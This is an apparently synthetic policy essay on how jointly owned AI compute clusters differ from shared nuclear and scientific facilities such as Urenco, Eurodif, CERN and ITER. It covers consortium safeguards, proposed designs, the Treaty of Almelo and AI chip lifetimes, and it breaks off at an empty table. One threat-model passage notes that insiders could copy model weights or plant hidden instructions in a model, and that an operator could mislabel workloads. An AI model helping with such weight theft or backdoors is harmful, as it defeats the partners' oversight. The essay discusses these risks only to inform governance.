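# How jointly owned AI clusters differ from nuclear and scientific consortia

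## Shared nuclear and scientific facilities, and the proposed AI clusters

A jointly owned AI cluster is a large set of AI chips that trains or runs frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) and belongs to several states, or to states and firms together. Nobody has built one at full scale, and the largest clusters all belong to companies. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have proposed one, and they tend to point to facilities that states share or once shared, such as uranium enrichment plants, the particle accelerators at CERN near Geneva, and the ITER fusion reactor in southern France.

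Joint ownership is appealing partly because it can restrain the owners. If foreign engineers work in a plant and foreign governments sit on its board, it is harder for a country to use the plant for something its partners would refuse. A consortium protection is any feature of joint ownership that has this effect. These protections developed around machines with particular physical limits, and AI clusters are quite different from those machines.

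### Enriching uranium

About 0.7 percent of the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, which splits readily and can keep a chain reaction going. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238, which is slightly heavier and can't. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while a bomb typically takes about 90 percent. The two kinds of atom behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants separate them using their small difference in weight.

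In a centrifuge plant, the operator turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeds it into a tall, thin cylinder that spins in a vacuum many hundreds of times a second. The heavier molecules move toward the wall, so the gas nearer the axis is a little richer in uranium-235. One pipe carries the richer gas to the next machine, and another carries the poorer gas back a stage. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them in a cascade.

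The machines that enrich uranium to 5 percent can also produce bomb material if an operator feeds reactor-grade gas back into the cascades or rearranges the pipes so that the gas passes through more stages. Most of the enrichment work is already done by the time uranium reaches reactor grade. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, and enriching it to 4 percent cuts that to 24. A country with a plant for reactor fuel therefore has most of what it needs for a bomb, as its neighbours know. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks such plants with material accounts, seals, cameras and inspections, collectively called safeguards.

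### Urenco, Eurodif, CERN and ITER

Urenco was founded in 1971 under the Treaty of Almelo, which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had signed the year before. It enriches uranium for power utilities at centrifuge plants in the three countries and one in New Mexico. The British and Dutch states own a third each, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, own the remaining third. Most of the mistrust was of West Germany, because a purely German enrichment plant, 25 years after the war, would have alarmed its neighbours and the Soviet Union. The West Germans did not want to depend on American fuel, or to be left out while the Netherlands and Britain, which had nuclear weapons, developed the centrifuge.

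France set up Eurodif in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden. Sweden soon left, and Iran, still under the Shah, took over its 10 percent through a joint holding company with France. Eurodif's single plant, at Tricastin in the Rhône valley, produced reactor fuel from 1979 to 2012 by an older method, gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. France built and ran the plant, and kept the barrier technology to itself because it did not want its know-how to spread. The other owners put in money in return for a claim on the product, and had to trust France to deliver it. After the revolution of 1979, Iran quarrelled with France for more than a decade over a loan and its contracts, and it never received any enriched uranium from its stake.

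Twelve European states founded CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, in 1954, and about twice as many now fund it. Its largest machine is a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border in which protons collide. CERN produces knowledge, which its founding convention requires it to publish, and the convention also rules out military work. Misuse by a partner was never much of a worry. The members argued about money and which country would host the laboratory, and the smaller ones did not want the larger ones to run it.

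ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Cadarache. China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed the agreement for it in 2006. It will sell no electricity. What the partners get is experience with a plasma hot enough to heat itself, and access to the know-how that comes out of building the machine. Most of them pay largely in components, so the main thing each has to fear from the others is a late or faulty part, or a departure. (The United States left the design phase in the late 1990s and came back in 2003.)

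Physical scale helps protect both CERN and ITER. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), an early proposal for a shared AI laboratory, notes that CERN controls access to its accelerators by having them all in one place, and that no single nation could replicate ITER because of its cost and complexity. It is less clear that an AI cluster would have the same advantage, since companies already build very large ones by themselves.

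### What an AI cluster is

A modern AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights, and fixed rules for combining them with the user's input. To train a model, developers start with random weights, have the model predict pieces of text or solve problems, measure the error, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Nearly all of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and accelerator chips, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia and AMD sell, do many multiplications at once. (Below, "chip" means this kind of processor, which is unrelated to particle accelerators.) A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips or more for weeks or months. The chips must constantly exchange results, so fast cabling between them matters nearly as much as the chips themselves.

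When training ends, the weights are a computer file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, which means giving it requests and collecting its answers. Running one copy takes a small fraction of the hardware used for training, but serving millions of people takes many copies. The same chips can train models, run them, and do many other jobs, such as weather simulations. Any job on a cluster is called a workload.

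*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) explains that the cost of using a model grows with the number of users in each country, while the cost of training it is the same however many people use it. The paper gives this as the reason for countries to pool their resources, since ten countries that share a training run pay for one run between them instead of ten.

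The best public source on the size of these sites is Epoch AI, a research group that works from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. The largest site it tracks, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has an estimated 1.475 million H100-equivalents and draws up to 1,246 megawatts for its computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. That ranking, from early November, still had Colossus 2 in second place, behind a site that Amazon owns in New Carlisle, Indiana. The ranking changes quickly, and Epoch AI calculates that the record for the largest site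 has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

A cluster's owner and its user can be different companies. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site, but Anthropic uses it. Oracle owns the site at Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI uses it. A single site can also run many workloads at the same time for different users. More than one party may therefore control a cluster even before any government joins.

### Unilateral use, and who might attempt it

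Unilateral use is the use of a shared facility by one partner, host government or operator without the consent the rules require. At a shared enrichment plant, the main concern is the production of bomb material. At an AI cluster, unilateral use could mean running training that the partners never approved, secretly adjusting the shared model to favour one party's interests when it answers everyone else, or taking a copy of the weights to run on other chips. Locking the partners out would also count.

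Three different culprits might do such things, and they have very different means.

The government of the host state (the country where the facility stands) has police, soldiers, courts and the power grid, so it can take over the building by force. It can also act more quietly, for example by ordering the operator to comply and forbidding it to tell the other owners. But it may lack people who can run the machine after a takeover.

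The company operating a cluster already employs the engineers who decide which workload runs on which chips, hold the administrators' passwords, and know better than any board member what a given run is for. It could misuse the cluster without force by mislabeling a workload, provided its partners couldn't tell the difference.

A few insiders with the right access could also act against both their employer and the governments. They could copy the weights or plant hidden instructions in a model, and the company might not find out before the shareholders do.

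Protecting against one of these threats does not protect against the others. Soldiers guarding the site can't stop an administrator who already has a password, and even a strict operating contract can't stop a government that can change the law the contract depends on.

### Three proposed designs

MAGIC, the oldest of the three, dates from 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a single, highly secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Signatory states would forbid training runs elsewhere above a set amount of computation, and the paper suggested 10^24 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications, FLOP for short). The laboratory would stay off the internet, its scientists would work in separate compartments, and it would be located in a neutral country such as Singapore. Neutrality would protect the project from a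 powerful host, though even a neutral host could use its police against the facility. The paper deliberately left political feasibility aside. Its threshold is also dated, since the Forethought design below allows members a thousand times as much computation before they need permission.

In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues, including researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed a very different plan. The Blueprint describes a partnership without the United States or China. Its members would be "AI bridge powers", countries with strengths in AI (researchers, data, some computing) but not enough of any of them to stay at the frontier alone. There is no fixed list of these countries. They would pool their computing and concentrate the work at a few core facilities, so not every member would host one. They would share costs and licences roughly in proportion to what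 each contributes. A streamlined leadership would make decisions quickly, overseen by the member states.

The Blueprint responds to a threat from outside the partnership. It estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing and China 15 percent, with 5 percent in the EU, and it warns that countries which rent from the leaders risk sabotage, manipulated models or a sudden cut-off. Abecassis and colleagues therefore want the partnership to use as little computing as possible in non-member states. But the same reasoning applies within the partnership, because a member that hosts a core facility has the same physical access to it as a non-member host would. The memo's outline of governance is too general to settle how the other members would restrain that host.

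It is also unclear whether the plan can still reach the frontier. The memo projected that the leading cluster of 2026 would cost $5.7 billion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) put the capital cost of New Carlisle at $39.3 billion in October of that year. The two figures may not count the same things (the memo's covers only hardware), but that is unlikely to account for a nearly sevenfold gap. The memo did say that the partners would probably have to invest much more to keep up, and that the plan assumes continued access to chips, which are mostly American.

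The third design gives the most detail on how the partners would divide power. Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) describes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The note defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would have nine founding states. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the other four, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, are important to the supply of advanced chips. China could join later, without a founder's rights. The project would hire one or more AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AGI, and members would agree not to train models above 10^27 FLOP outside the project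 without permission. Half of the computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding states.

Votes would be allocated by ownership, and the United States would own 52 percent. The other eight founders would own 15 percent between them, countries that follow the rules without joining would get 10 percent, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale to later members, including companies. Ordinary questions would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. These decisions include the choice of company, the limits on what values the AI may have, and the release of a model or its weights.

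The second condition matters more than it seems to, because companies may own shares but not vote them. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, only the other 77 percent would carry votes, and the United States' 52 percent would be 67.5 percent of those, just over two-thirds. It could then win the weighted vote without a single ally, and only the count of founders could stop it. Yet the draft treaty at the end of the note, which restates the voting rules, leaves out the count of founders. This is probably a slip (Forethought calls the note work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong), but it would remove the only remaining check on the United States in this case.

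Starting a training run is not on the list of major decisions either, although the project would have to follow a safety policy approved by a two-thirds majority of votes. A run that followed this policy could be lawful even if eight founders disliked it. It would not count as unilateral use, because the rules would not require anyone else's consent.

The note proposes giving every founder's leadership access to off switches for the data centres and splitting the encrypted weights among the founders, expressly in case the United States, as host, takes full control of the sites once AGI exists. It pays much less attention to the contracted companies and their staff. It does make a general demand for very strong information security, but the stated aim is to stop theft by states outside the project.

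### What Europe already co-owns

Shared public computing already exists on a smaller scale. The European Union and participating countries pool money for supercomputers through a legal body called the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers* reports twelve procurements so far.

In August 2026, EuroHPC JU (2026) announced a €387.8 million contract with the French manufacturer Bull for LUMI-AI, one of the newest shared AI clusters. The price includes installation and maintenance of the supercomputer, which will be in Kajaani, Finland. EuroHPC pays half, and a consortium of Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland pays the rest. The two sides allocate computing time in line with their investments. Helenius (2026) writes in *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*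 that EuroHPC legally owns the machine and the consortium hosts it, and expects it to start work in the second half of 2027. The main users will be start-ups and smaller firms, but academic researchers will also have access.

So European states do have practice in owning AI hardware together and dividing up its hours. They have no practice with anything the size of a frontier cluster. Rißka, in *LUMI AI Factory*, reports that the partners gave no final performance figures for LUMI-AI, but one can bound its size from what they did promise, which is ten times the AI capacity of the existing LUMI next door. That machine has 2,978 nodes with four AMD chips each, according to LUMI's *GPU nodes*, which makes 11,912 chips. Count every one of them as a full H100, which is generous, multiply by ten, and the result is about 119,000 H100-equivalents, a twelfth of Colossus 2. At the precision common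 in AI training the older AMD chip has only about two-fifths of an H100's peak performance, so a thirtieth is likelier. (This assumes that "ten times" refers to the same kind of arithmetic, and manufacturers don't always mean that.)

LUMI-AI is also far cheaper than New Carlisle. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*, converts the contract to roughly $449 million, and New Carlisle cost almost 90 times that. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the contract excludes the building. But Rißka gives €650 million for the whole programme, including a quantum computer and a service centre, and New Carlisle still cost about 50 times as much. A partner that seized LUMI-AI would gain a useful research machine but nothing close to the frontier, so its owners have little reason to fear one another.

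Europe plans larger sites, called AI "gigafactories". The Blueprint relied on having five of them by 2027, each with more than 100,000 chips. EuroHPC JU opened the call for consortia to build and operate them only at the end of July 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the fastest projects go from empty land to operation in a little under two years, so 2028 looks more realistic. Epoch AI projects that the largest single site will already have about 2 million H100-equivalents by October 2027.

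## What each consortium protection depends on

An AI cluster differs from an enrichment plant in many ways, but most of them don't affect whether one partner could misuse it. One difference that does seem to matter is that enriched uranium leaves the plant in heavy steel cylinders, while a trained model can leave as a file. To tell which differences matter, one has to know why each protection worked.

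### The form of the argument

Each protection worked at a consortium because a certain condition held there. It carries over to AI clusters if that condition also holds for them, and not otherwise. A difference between the two kinds of facility matters only if it breaks such a condition, and it can break the condition behind one protection without affecting the others.

In Eurodif, France shared the fuel but not the barrier technology. This worked because members couldn't learn how to enrich more from the reactor fuel they received. An AI partnership would lose this protection if it gave members copies of the finished model, because a model is a file that they could run on their own chips. If members could only send requests and get answers back, they would receive something closer to fuel, and the protection might survive.

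The conclusion is weaker than it looks, because partners who lose the old protection when the condition fails may find another way to the same end, such as encryption. The protection can also fail when the condition holds if something else is missing, such as a government's willingness to use its veto.

The first step is a claim about history, so it can also be wrong. If a protection never really worked at Urenco, an AI cluster is no worse off than Urenco for lacking it.

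### Seven protections

Shared plants and laboratories have relied on seven protections, in different mixtures.

1. A shared veto lets one partner refuse what the others want. It depends on the owners being able to stop the operator. The Treaty of Almelo, printed in the UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), puts Urenco under a Joint Committee in which each of the three governments has one vote and every decision must be unanimous. The committee can issue directives that the company has to carry out. But a directive needs unanimity too. A single government can therefore refuse a new site or an export, but it can't order a halt by itself.

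2. Use limits tell the operator what it may not make, and inspectors check. They work if the forbidden use looks different from the permitted one and takes long enough for someone to react. At an enrichment plant, inspectors can look for rearranged pipes or for gas going through the cascades a second time.

3. Withheld know-how, as at Eurodif, depends on the product not carrying the capability.

4. Supply leverage is the threat to stop selling a partner fuel, parts or new machines. It depends on scarcity. A partner that can buy the same thing elsewhere will shrug.

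5. Spread sites make it less useful to seize any one of them, provided that a part can't do the work of the whole. ITER comes close to this, since none of the partners makes a complete reactor. Urenco doesn't. Each of its plants enriches uranium on its own, so a government that took over the plant on its soil would have a working plant.

6. A stake at risk gives each partner something to lose. The assets have to last, and the prize for breaking the rules has to be smaller than the loss. Eurodif's plant ran for 33 years, which is long enough for future deliveries to weigh on anyone's calculations.

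7. Mixed staff and open exchange mean that foreigners are around to notice things. The partners have to be able to see the work without thereby taking the prize. At CERN this is easy, because the results go to everybody anyway. Almelo has a thinner version, in which representatives of the governments visit one another to make sure that the safeguards procedures work.

No consortium had all seven protections, and some of them conflict. The more foreign engineers learn about a machine, the less its owner is withholding, so Eurodif and CERN could hardly have used each other's methods. The protections also restrain different people. A government with billions invested in a plant may hesitate to seize it, but an employee who wants to copy a file has no such investment.

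### Critics of the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for guidance on AI, and answers the common objection that the two technologies are too different for lessons to transfer. Critics point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is useful across the whole economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private actors do much of the research, people disagree about the risks, and the technology develops quickly and unpredictably.

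Hatz accepts the differences but argues that much of this literature doesn't need the two fields to be closely alike. Some authors borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted nuclear deterrence into the idea that states might refrain from rushing to build superintelligence if rivals could sabotage the infrastructure it needs. Others cite the 1940s proposals for international control of atomic energy to show that governments have taken ideas this ambitious seriously before.

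A third use is to find out what won't work. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will see similar AI plans as unfair. Forethought's design, with its 52 percent American share, would probably face this objection. If a policy worked for uranium but can't work for AI, it is useful to know which differences between the two fields explain why.

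This seems right, and it is more useful if we consider each difference separately. Most of the differences critics list affect only one or two protections. AI's wide usefulness threatens use limits, because a forbidden job may look like a permitted one, but it doesn't affect supply leverage. The role of private firms affects the shared veto, since a firm may be able to ignore its owners. Disagreement about risks may stop governments from founding a consortium, but it doesn't break any of the seven conditions once one exists.

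Hatz reports two limits that Sastry and colleagues found in the comparison between chips and uranium. Chips give off no radiation, so inspectors have a harder time detecting them, and the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Such a release is a problem for anyone who hopes to withhold the capability, and better inspection of chips wouldn't solve it. Detecting chips may still be manageable. Baker, another author in the review, studied how states verify nuclear arms control and concluded that verifying AI might become no harder, if checks concentrate on hardware and governments prepare the methods early.

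The review is weaker as evidence that the lessons are sound. Hatz included only works that draw on nuclear history to learn something about AI, so the 43 are unlikely to include any by people who consider the exercise pointless. The review also covers mostly inspectorates and arms treaties and hardly any jointly owned enrichment plants, so information about those plants has to come from their own treaties.

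### What the Treaty of Almelo forbids

Urenco is the obvious model for a consortium that keeps a dangerous technology peaceful. Urenco (2017) wrote that the treaty "ensures the peaceful application of nuclear power".

On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked it to help re-establish a fuel cycle for defence reactors, in practice those in submarines. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent arms control experts, gives the background in *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program*. Britain made highly enriched uranium at Capenhurst, in north-west England, until 1962, and has since relied on the United States. The United States ended all production in 1992 and no longer has a plant that could resume it. British submarine reactors run on weapon-grade uranium, so Britain is planning to make the same material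 that is used in bombs.

Three articles of the treaty might stand in the way.

Article III bars the three governments from exploiting the centrifuge commercially outside the partnership. A government that plans new centrifuge research with a commercial aim must first offer the programme to the joint company and wait four months for an answer. But the article does not explicitly limit non-commercial ventures, such as a plant that makes fuel for the navy.

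In Article VI, the governments make two promises. One is that no information, equipment or nuclear material from the collaboration will help a non-nuclear-weapon state acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty defines such a state as one that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The promise therefore covers Germany and the Netherlands but not Britain, which tested its first bomb in 1952.

The governments' other promise is that the joint company will not produce "weapons grade uranium for the manufacture of nuclear weapons" or other nuclear explosives. This promise does apply at Capenhurst, but it limits the purpose as well as the grade, so it does not cover weapon-grade uranium for a submarine reactor. An inspector can measure how enriched the uranium is, but what a government intends to do with it later is much harder to check. The UK Parliament's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2024)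 records a government statement that the fuel cycle will respect both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Britain's voluntary 1995 moratorium on fissile material for weapons. The International Panel on Fissile Materials thinks that Britain would need new measures to prove it was complying.

Article VII requires "appropriate" safeguards. Britain's included inspections by Euratom, the European Union's nuclear authority, until Britain left it as part of Brexit. The remaining safeguards come from a voluntary agreement with the IAEA. Capenhurst would have to stay on the list of sites open to the agency, but if the plant produced military material, Britain could legally withdraw that material from safeguards.

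The Treaty of Almelo therefore binds Germany and the Netherlands tightly, binds the joint company on one point, and leaves the British government largely free.

### Who could still block the plan

To make submarine fuel in Urenco's existing halls, Britain would need the cooperation of the other shareholders. The International Panel on Fissile Materials considers it unlikely that they would agree to military production inside a commercial company. The panel considers a separate British plant more practical. Article VII would not apply to that plant because it would be outside Urenco. The Joint Committee would also have no clear power over it, since the treaty lets the committee approve sites only for the joint companies' own installations.

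Britain would still need centrifuges. Urenco gets its centrifuges from the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which it owns equally with the French company Orano. Another agreement, the Treaty of Cardiff of 2005, governs ETC's work on centrifuges. It gives the partner governments no explicit power to refuse Britain the machines, but its guarantee of supply doesn't cover a military plant either. The Netherlands, Germany and France would be left with the ordinary votes of a company's owners, and each could have its representatives vote against the sale.

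So the strongest protection left in this case is the power to withhold supplies, which is exercised through a company board. The International Panel on Fissile Materials notes that governments would probably make the decision, but it would formally be an internal corporate matter and the public might learn little about it. France is very unlikely to object, because its enrichment plant uses ETC centrifuges and supplies uranium for naval reactors, though at low enrichment.

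Britain could also leave the treaty on one year's notice. The use limits and safeguards would continue until the parties agreed on replacements, but these clauses hardly affect Britain.

### The Dutch and German responses

The Dutch government answered on the day of the announcement in a letter from the foreign minister to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Berendsen, 2026). Berendsen wrote that Britain had reserved the right, when Urenco was founded, to use the company's technology for national defence, and that Urenco therefore has to cooperate. The cabinet sees the British plan as a contribution to the security of the Netherlands and its allies. An accompanying memo added that the nature of the subject ruled out further public detail.

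The source of the obligation to cooperate is unclear. Berendsen cites no article, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials could not tell whether anyone had put the reservation in writing at the time. One possible source is a less noticed part of Article III. In the UK Government's text of the treaty, the joint company must try to meet all orders for enrichment from customers in the three countries, and must meet an order if the customer's side supplies any missing finance. It is debatable whether this covers an order for a navy.

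The reservation also matters because Article IV bars a government from using information it received under the treaty for anything but the collaboration, "except as may otherwise be agreed". If a British military plant relied on Dutch or German know-how, Britain would seem to need such an agreement. An understanding from 1970 could serve as one. If that understanding doesn't exist, the Dutch and Germans may have a stronger legal objection than either has raised.

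Germany had made no public statement on the request when the panel published its analysis in July. In August Urenco confirmed to the newspaper taz that the request concerned Capenhurst, according to *Deutscher Urananreicherer* (Wyputta, 2026), an article on whether Berlin could veto the plan. The federal government has had no shares of its own to vote because RWE and E.ON hold the German third of Urenco.

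That may soon change, as German media reported in mid-November that the federal government had set aside about €4 billion to buy the utilities out. *Militärische Interessen* (2026), from the campaign site umweltFAIRaendern, relays one of these reports, in which insiders say the utilities want to sell because the stake has had no strategic value for them since Germany gave up nuclear power, and because Urenco is doing more and more military work at Britain's request. RWE and E.ON declined to comment on what they called rumours.

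According to taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026), the government apparently wants the company for military purposes as well. Mona Neubaur, whose ministry in North Rhine-Westphalia supervises Germany's only enrichment plant, told Wyputta (*Atomare Rüstung*, 2026) that the reports left her stunned. She objected to federal support for a shift from energy to military uses.

If the purchase goes through, the German government will have a direct vote in Urenco and, through Urenco, a say in ETC. It could then block the centrifuges more easily, but a government that buys into the company partly for military reasons seems unlikely to do so. None of the reports on the purchase describes a German decision on the British request.

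### Urenco as a baseline

Urenco's 2017 statement describes stronger protections than the company really has, so comparing AI clusters with that description makes them look worse than Urenco in places where the two share a weakness. For example, a joint AI project couldn't stop its host from building a second, military cluster with skills its engineers had learned in the first, and the Treaty of Almelo doesn't stop Britain from doing much the same with centrifuges. This is a fair objection to joint AI projects and may be a good reason to dislike them, but it doesn't justify trusting them less than Urenco.

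Britain asked openly and its partners seem inclined to help, so the British plan isn't clearly unilateral use, either. If the Dutch are right about the reservation, the rules require very little consent. Similarly, the host of a shared AI cluster could make a lawful request, receive a friendly letter from one partner and get no reply from another.

West Germany was the partner that worried people in 1970, and the treaty is still strict with Germany, so none of this makes Urenco a failure. Germany has also had other reasons not to build a bomb, so the treaty doesn't fully explain why it hasn't. The drafters did much less to restrain Britain, which already had one. An AI consortium with a dominant member would start from a similar position, and its other members would want to know whether that member still needed something from them, as Britain still needs centrifuges.

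## How long the equipment stays useful

Britain needs to buy centrifuges from its partners only until it has filled a plant. The machines would then run for decades, so a partner that refused to sell more would have little leverage over Britain. AI chips need replacing sooner, but estimates of their useful life range from one year to more than nine, partly because people define the term differently.

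A machine's physical life ends when it breaks down for good. Its economic life ends when it is no longer worth the cost of running, even if it still works. Its competitive life ends when rivals have so much more capacity that it no longer matters at the frontier.

### Plants and accelerators

Eurodif's gaseous diffusion plant at Tricastin ran from 1979 until June 2012, and it hadn't worn out when it closed. Diffusion uses about 50 times as much electricity as centrifuges for the same amount of enrichment, and by 2012 the plant's French owner had built a centrifuge plant on the same site. Urenco was already running centrifuges commercially around 1980, yet the diffusion plant remained worth running for about three more decades.

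Centrifuges last about as long. The rotor touches almost nothing as it spins, so operators leave the machine running and rarely service it. Some centrifuges that Urenco installed in the 1980s ran for about 30 years. Its New Mexico plant started production in 2010 and is still fairly young by this standard.

CERN's first accelerator, the Synchrocyclotron, worked from 1957 to 1990. The Proton Synchrotron followed in 1959 and is still part of the chain of machines that speeds up protons for the big ring. It held the world energy record for only a few months, until the Brookhaven laboratory in New York State started a larger machine in 1960, so a competitive life can be short in physics too. The present collider, the LHC, has done much better. It started in 2008, took the record in 2009 and still has it, and CERN plans to run it until about 2041. (The collider before it, LEP, lasted only from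 1989 to 2000, because CERN wanted the tunnel.)

### The dispute over chip lives

A company that buys a chip spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it, which accountants call depreciation. A longer expected life therefore makes each year's profit look better. According to National Law Review's *Deep Quarry* (2025), the large technology companies steadily lengthened the lives they assumed for their servers between 2020 and 2024. Most now assume five to six years. In 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its estimate.

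In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, accused the companies of overstating their profits by assuming their equipment would last too long. He thought two to three years was realistic, and that the overstatement would total $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, Kshirsagar gives a lower estimate of one to three years, citing an unnamed Google architect who thought that chips under the usual AI load last one to two years, and three at most.

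That claim is about physical life, and the best measurements contradict it. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers Delta, a machine at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Over 895 days, its operators replaced 4 of its 448 A100s, the chip Nvidia launched in 2020, or about 0.4 percent a year. If the architect were right, most of them would have failed by then. The operators also replaced 2 of 608 newer H100s in 146 days, or about 0.8 percent a year, but two failures are too few to estimate a rate precisely.

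The chips' bad reputation may come from the errors recorded in the same logs. Cui and colleagues counted 14,821 serious errors on the A100s, about one every hour and a half across the machine. Many of these errors kill the running job, which is expensive on a big training run. But the operators could almost always get the chip working again with a reset or restart.

Delta's A100s were used fairly lightly, with an average utilisation of about 51 percent. According to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), the chips in Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, do intensive computing for five to six years, during which they are busy 85 to 94 percent of the time, and then do lighter work for several more years.

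How long a chip stays profitable is harder to settle. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports calculations by Chris Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, that an H100 makes $36,000 in its second year and loses more than $4,400 in its fourth. Brightman accepts that the chip still works by then, but argues that newer chips do so much more computing per watt that companies short of electricity can't afford to keep running the old ones.

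So far, shortage seems to have kept older AI chips useful for longer. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* describes a contract for A100s that runs into 2029. Mike Intrator, chief executive of the chip rental company CoreWeave, disclosed the deal in August 2026. It would end nine years after Nvidia launched the A100, although CoreWeave may have bought its own chips later. Intrator had said earlier that when a contract for a batch of H100s ran out, the company rebooked them at once at 95 percent of the original price. The A100 deal is only one contract, though, and CoreWeave needs investors to believe that old chips stay valuable.

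Rental prices are a broader test, but the published figures conflict, mostly because they measure different things. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $1.60 an hour in November 2026 for chips released between 2020 and 2023, a group that mixes H100s with cheaper chips. For the H100 alone, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised price of $3.53 in mid-October and a price of $2.74 from actual transactions. The transaction price is therefore the best current figure for an H100.

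An H100 rented at that price every hour of the year would bring in about $24,000, before the costs of electricity, staff and the building. Kshirsagar puts the purchase price at roughly $30,000. Companies began installing H100s in late 2022, so many of them are now in their fourth year. Brightman expected a loss in that year, but his prediction looks wrong for now.

Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* points the same way for the A100. Ornn, which sells data on computing prices, found that customers had rented 90 percent of the A100s on offer in September 2026, up from 74 percent in March, while the price rose 20 percent. It also estimates that a five-year rental costs 80 percent as much per hour as a one-month rental. By the end of such a contract the A100 would be more than eleven years old. (The long-term prices are analysts' estimates, and nobody has to sell at them.)

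Second-hand prices have fallen much further than rental prices. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) tracked used chips until March 2026, when a 40-gigabyte A100 sold for $1,900, 84 percent below its original price. The V100, which is two years older, sold for $60, a drop of 99 percent. The most likely reason for the gap between rental and second-hand prices is that renters are also paying for a powered, cooled and connected place to run the chip, which is scarce, while buyers get only the chip.

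Five to six years therefore looks like a reasonable, perhaps slightly cautious, estimate of a chip's economic life as long as the shortage lasts. If new chips became plentiful, customers could quickly abandon old ones. The hourly price for Sarı's oldest group has already fallen from $1.77 to $1.06 in two years.

Burry's figure of two to three years better fits how long chips stay competitive. Kshirsagar also makes this point by comparing AI chips with optical fibre after the telecom bust of the early 2000s. Companies that bought bankrupt firms' fibre could use it for decades, but a newcomer who buys three-year-old chips cheaply still faces rivals with current ones.

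### A fixed share of a growing total

How long a cluster stays competitive depends on how fast everyone else is building. If the world's AI computing capacity grows g-fold every year and the cluster stays the same, its share after t years is its initial share divided by g^t.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world total tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents. A tenth of that is 2 million, slightly more than OpenAI was using at the time. If the total keeps tripling every year (g = 3), a cluster that starts with 10 percent of it and adds no chips will have about 0.4 percent three years later. To hold its share, the owners would have to triple its capacity every year, so two thirds of the capacity at the end of each year would be new.

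Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI published a newer growth rate on 29 October 2026. They found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This rate measures additions, but if additions keep growing at a steady rate, total computing power soon grows at the same rate, because each year's additions are larger than all earlier additions combined. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, though they aren't statistically significant.

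By contrast, world uranium enrichment capacity grew about 2 percent a year, from roughly 50 million separative work units (SWU) a year in the early 2010s to a little over 60 million a decade later. The SWU is the industry's standard measure of the effort needed to enrich uranium.

| Yearly growth of the world total | What remains of a 10% share after three years | New capacity in each year-end stock needed to hold the share |
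|---|---|---|
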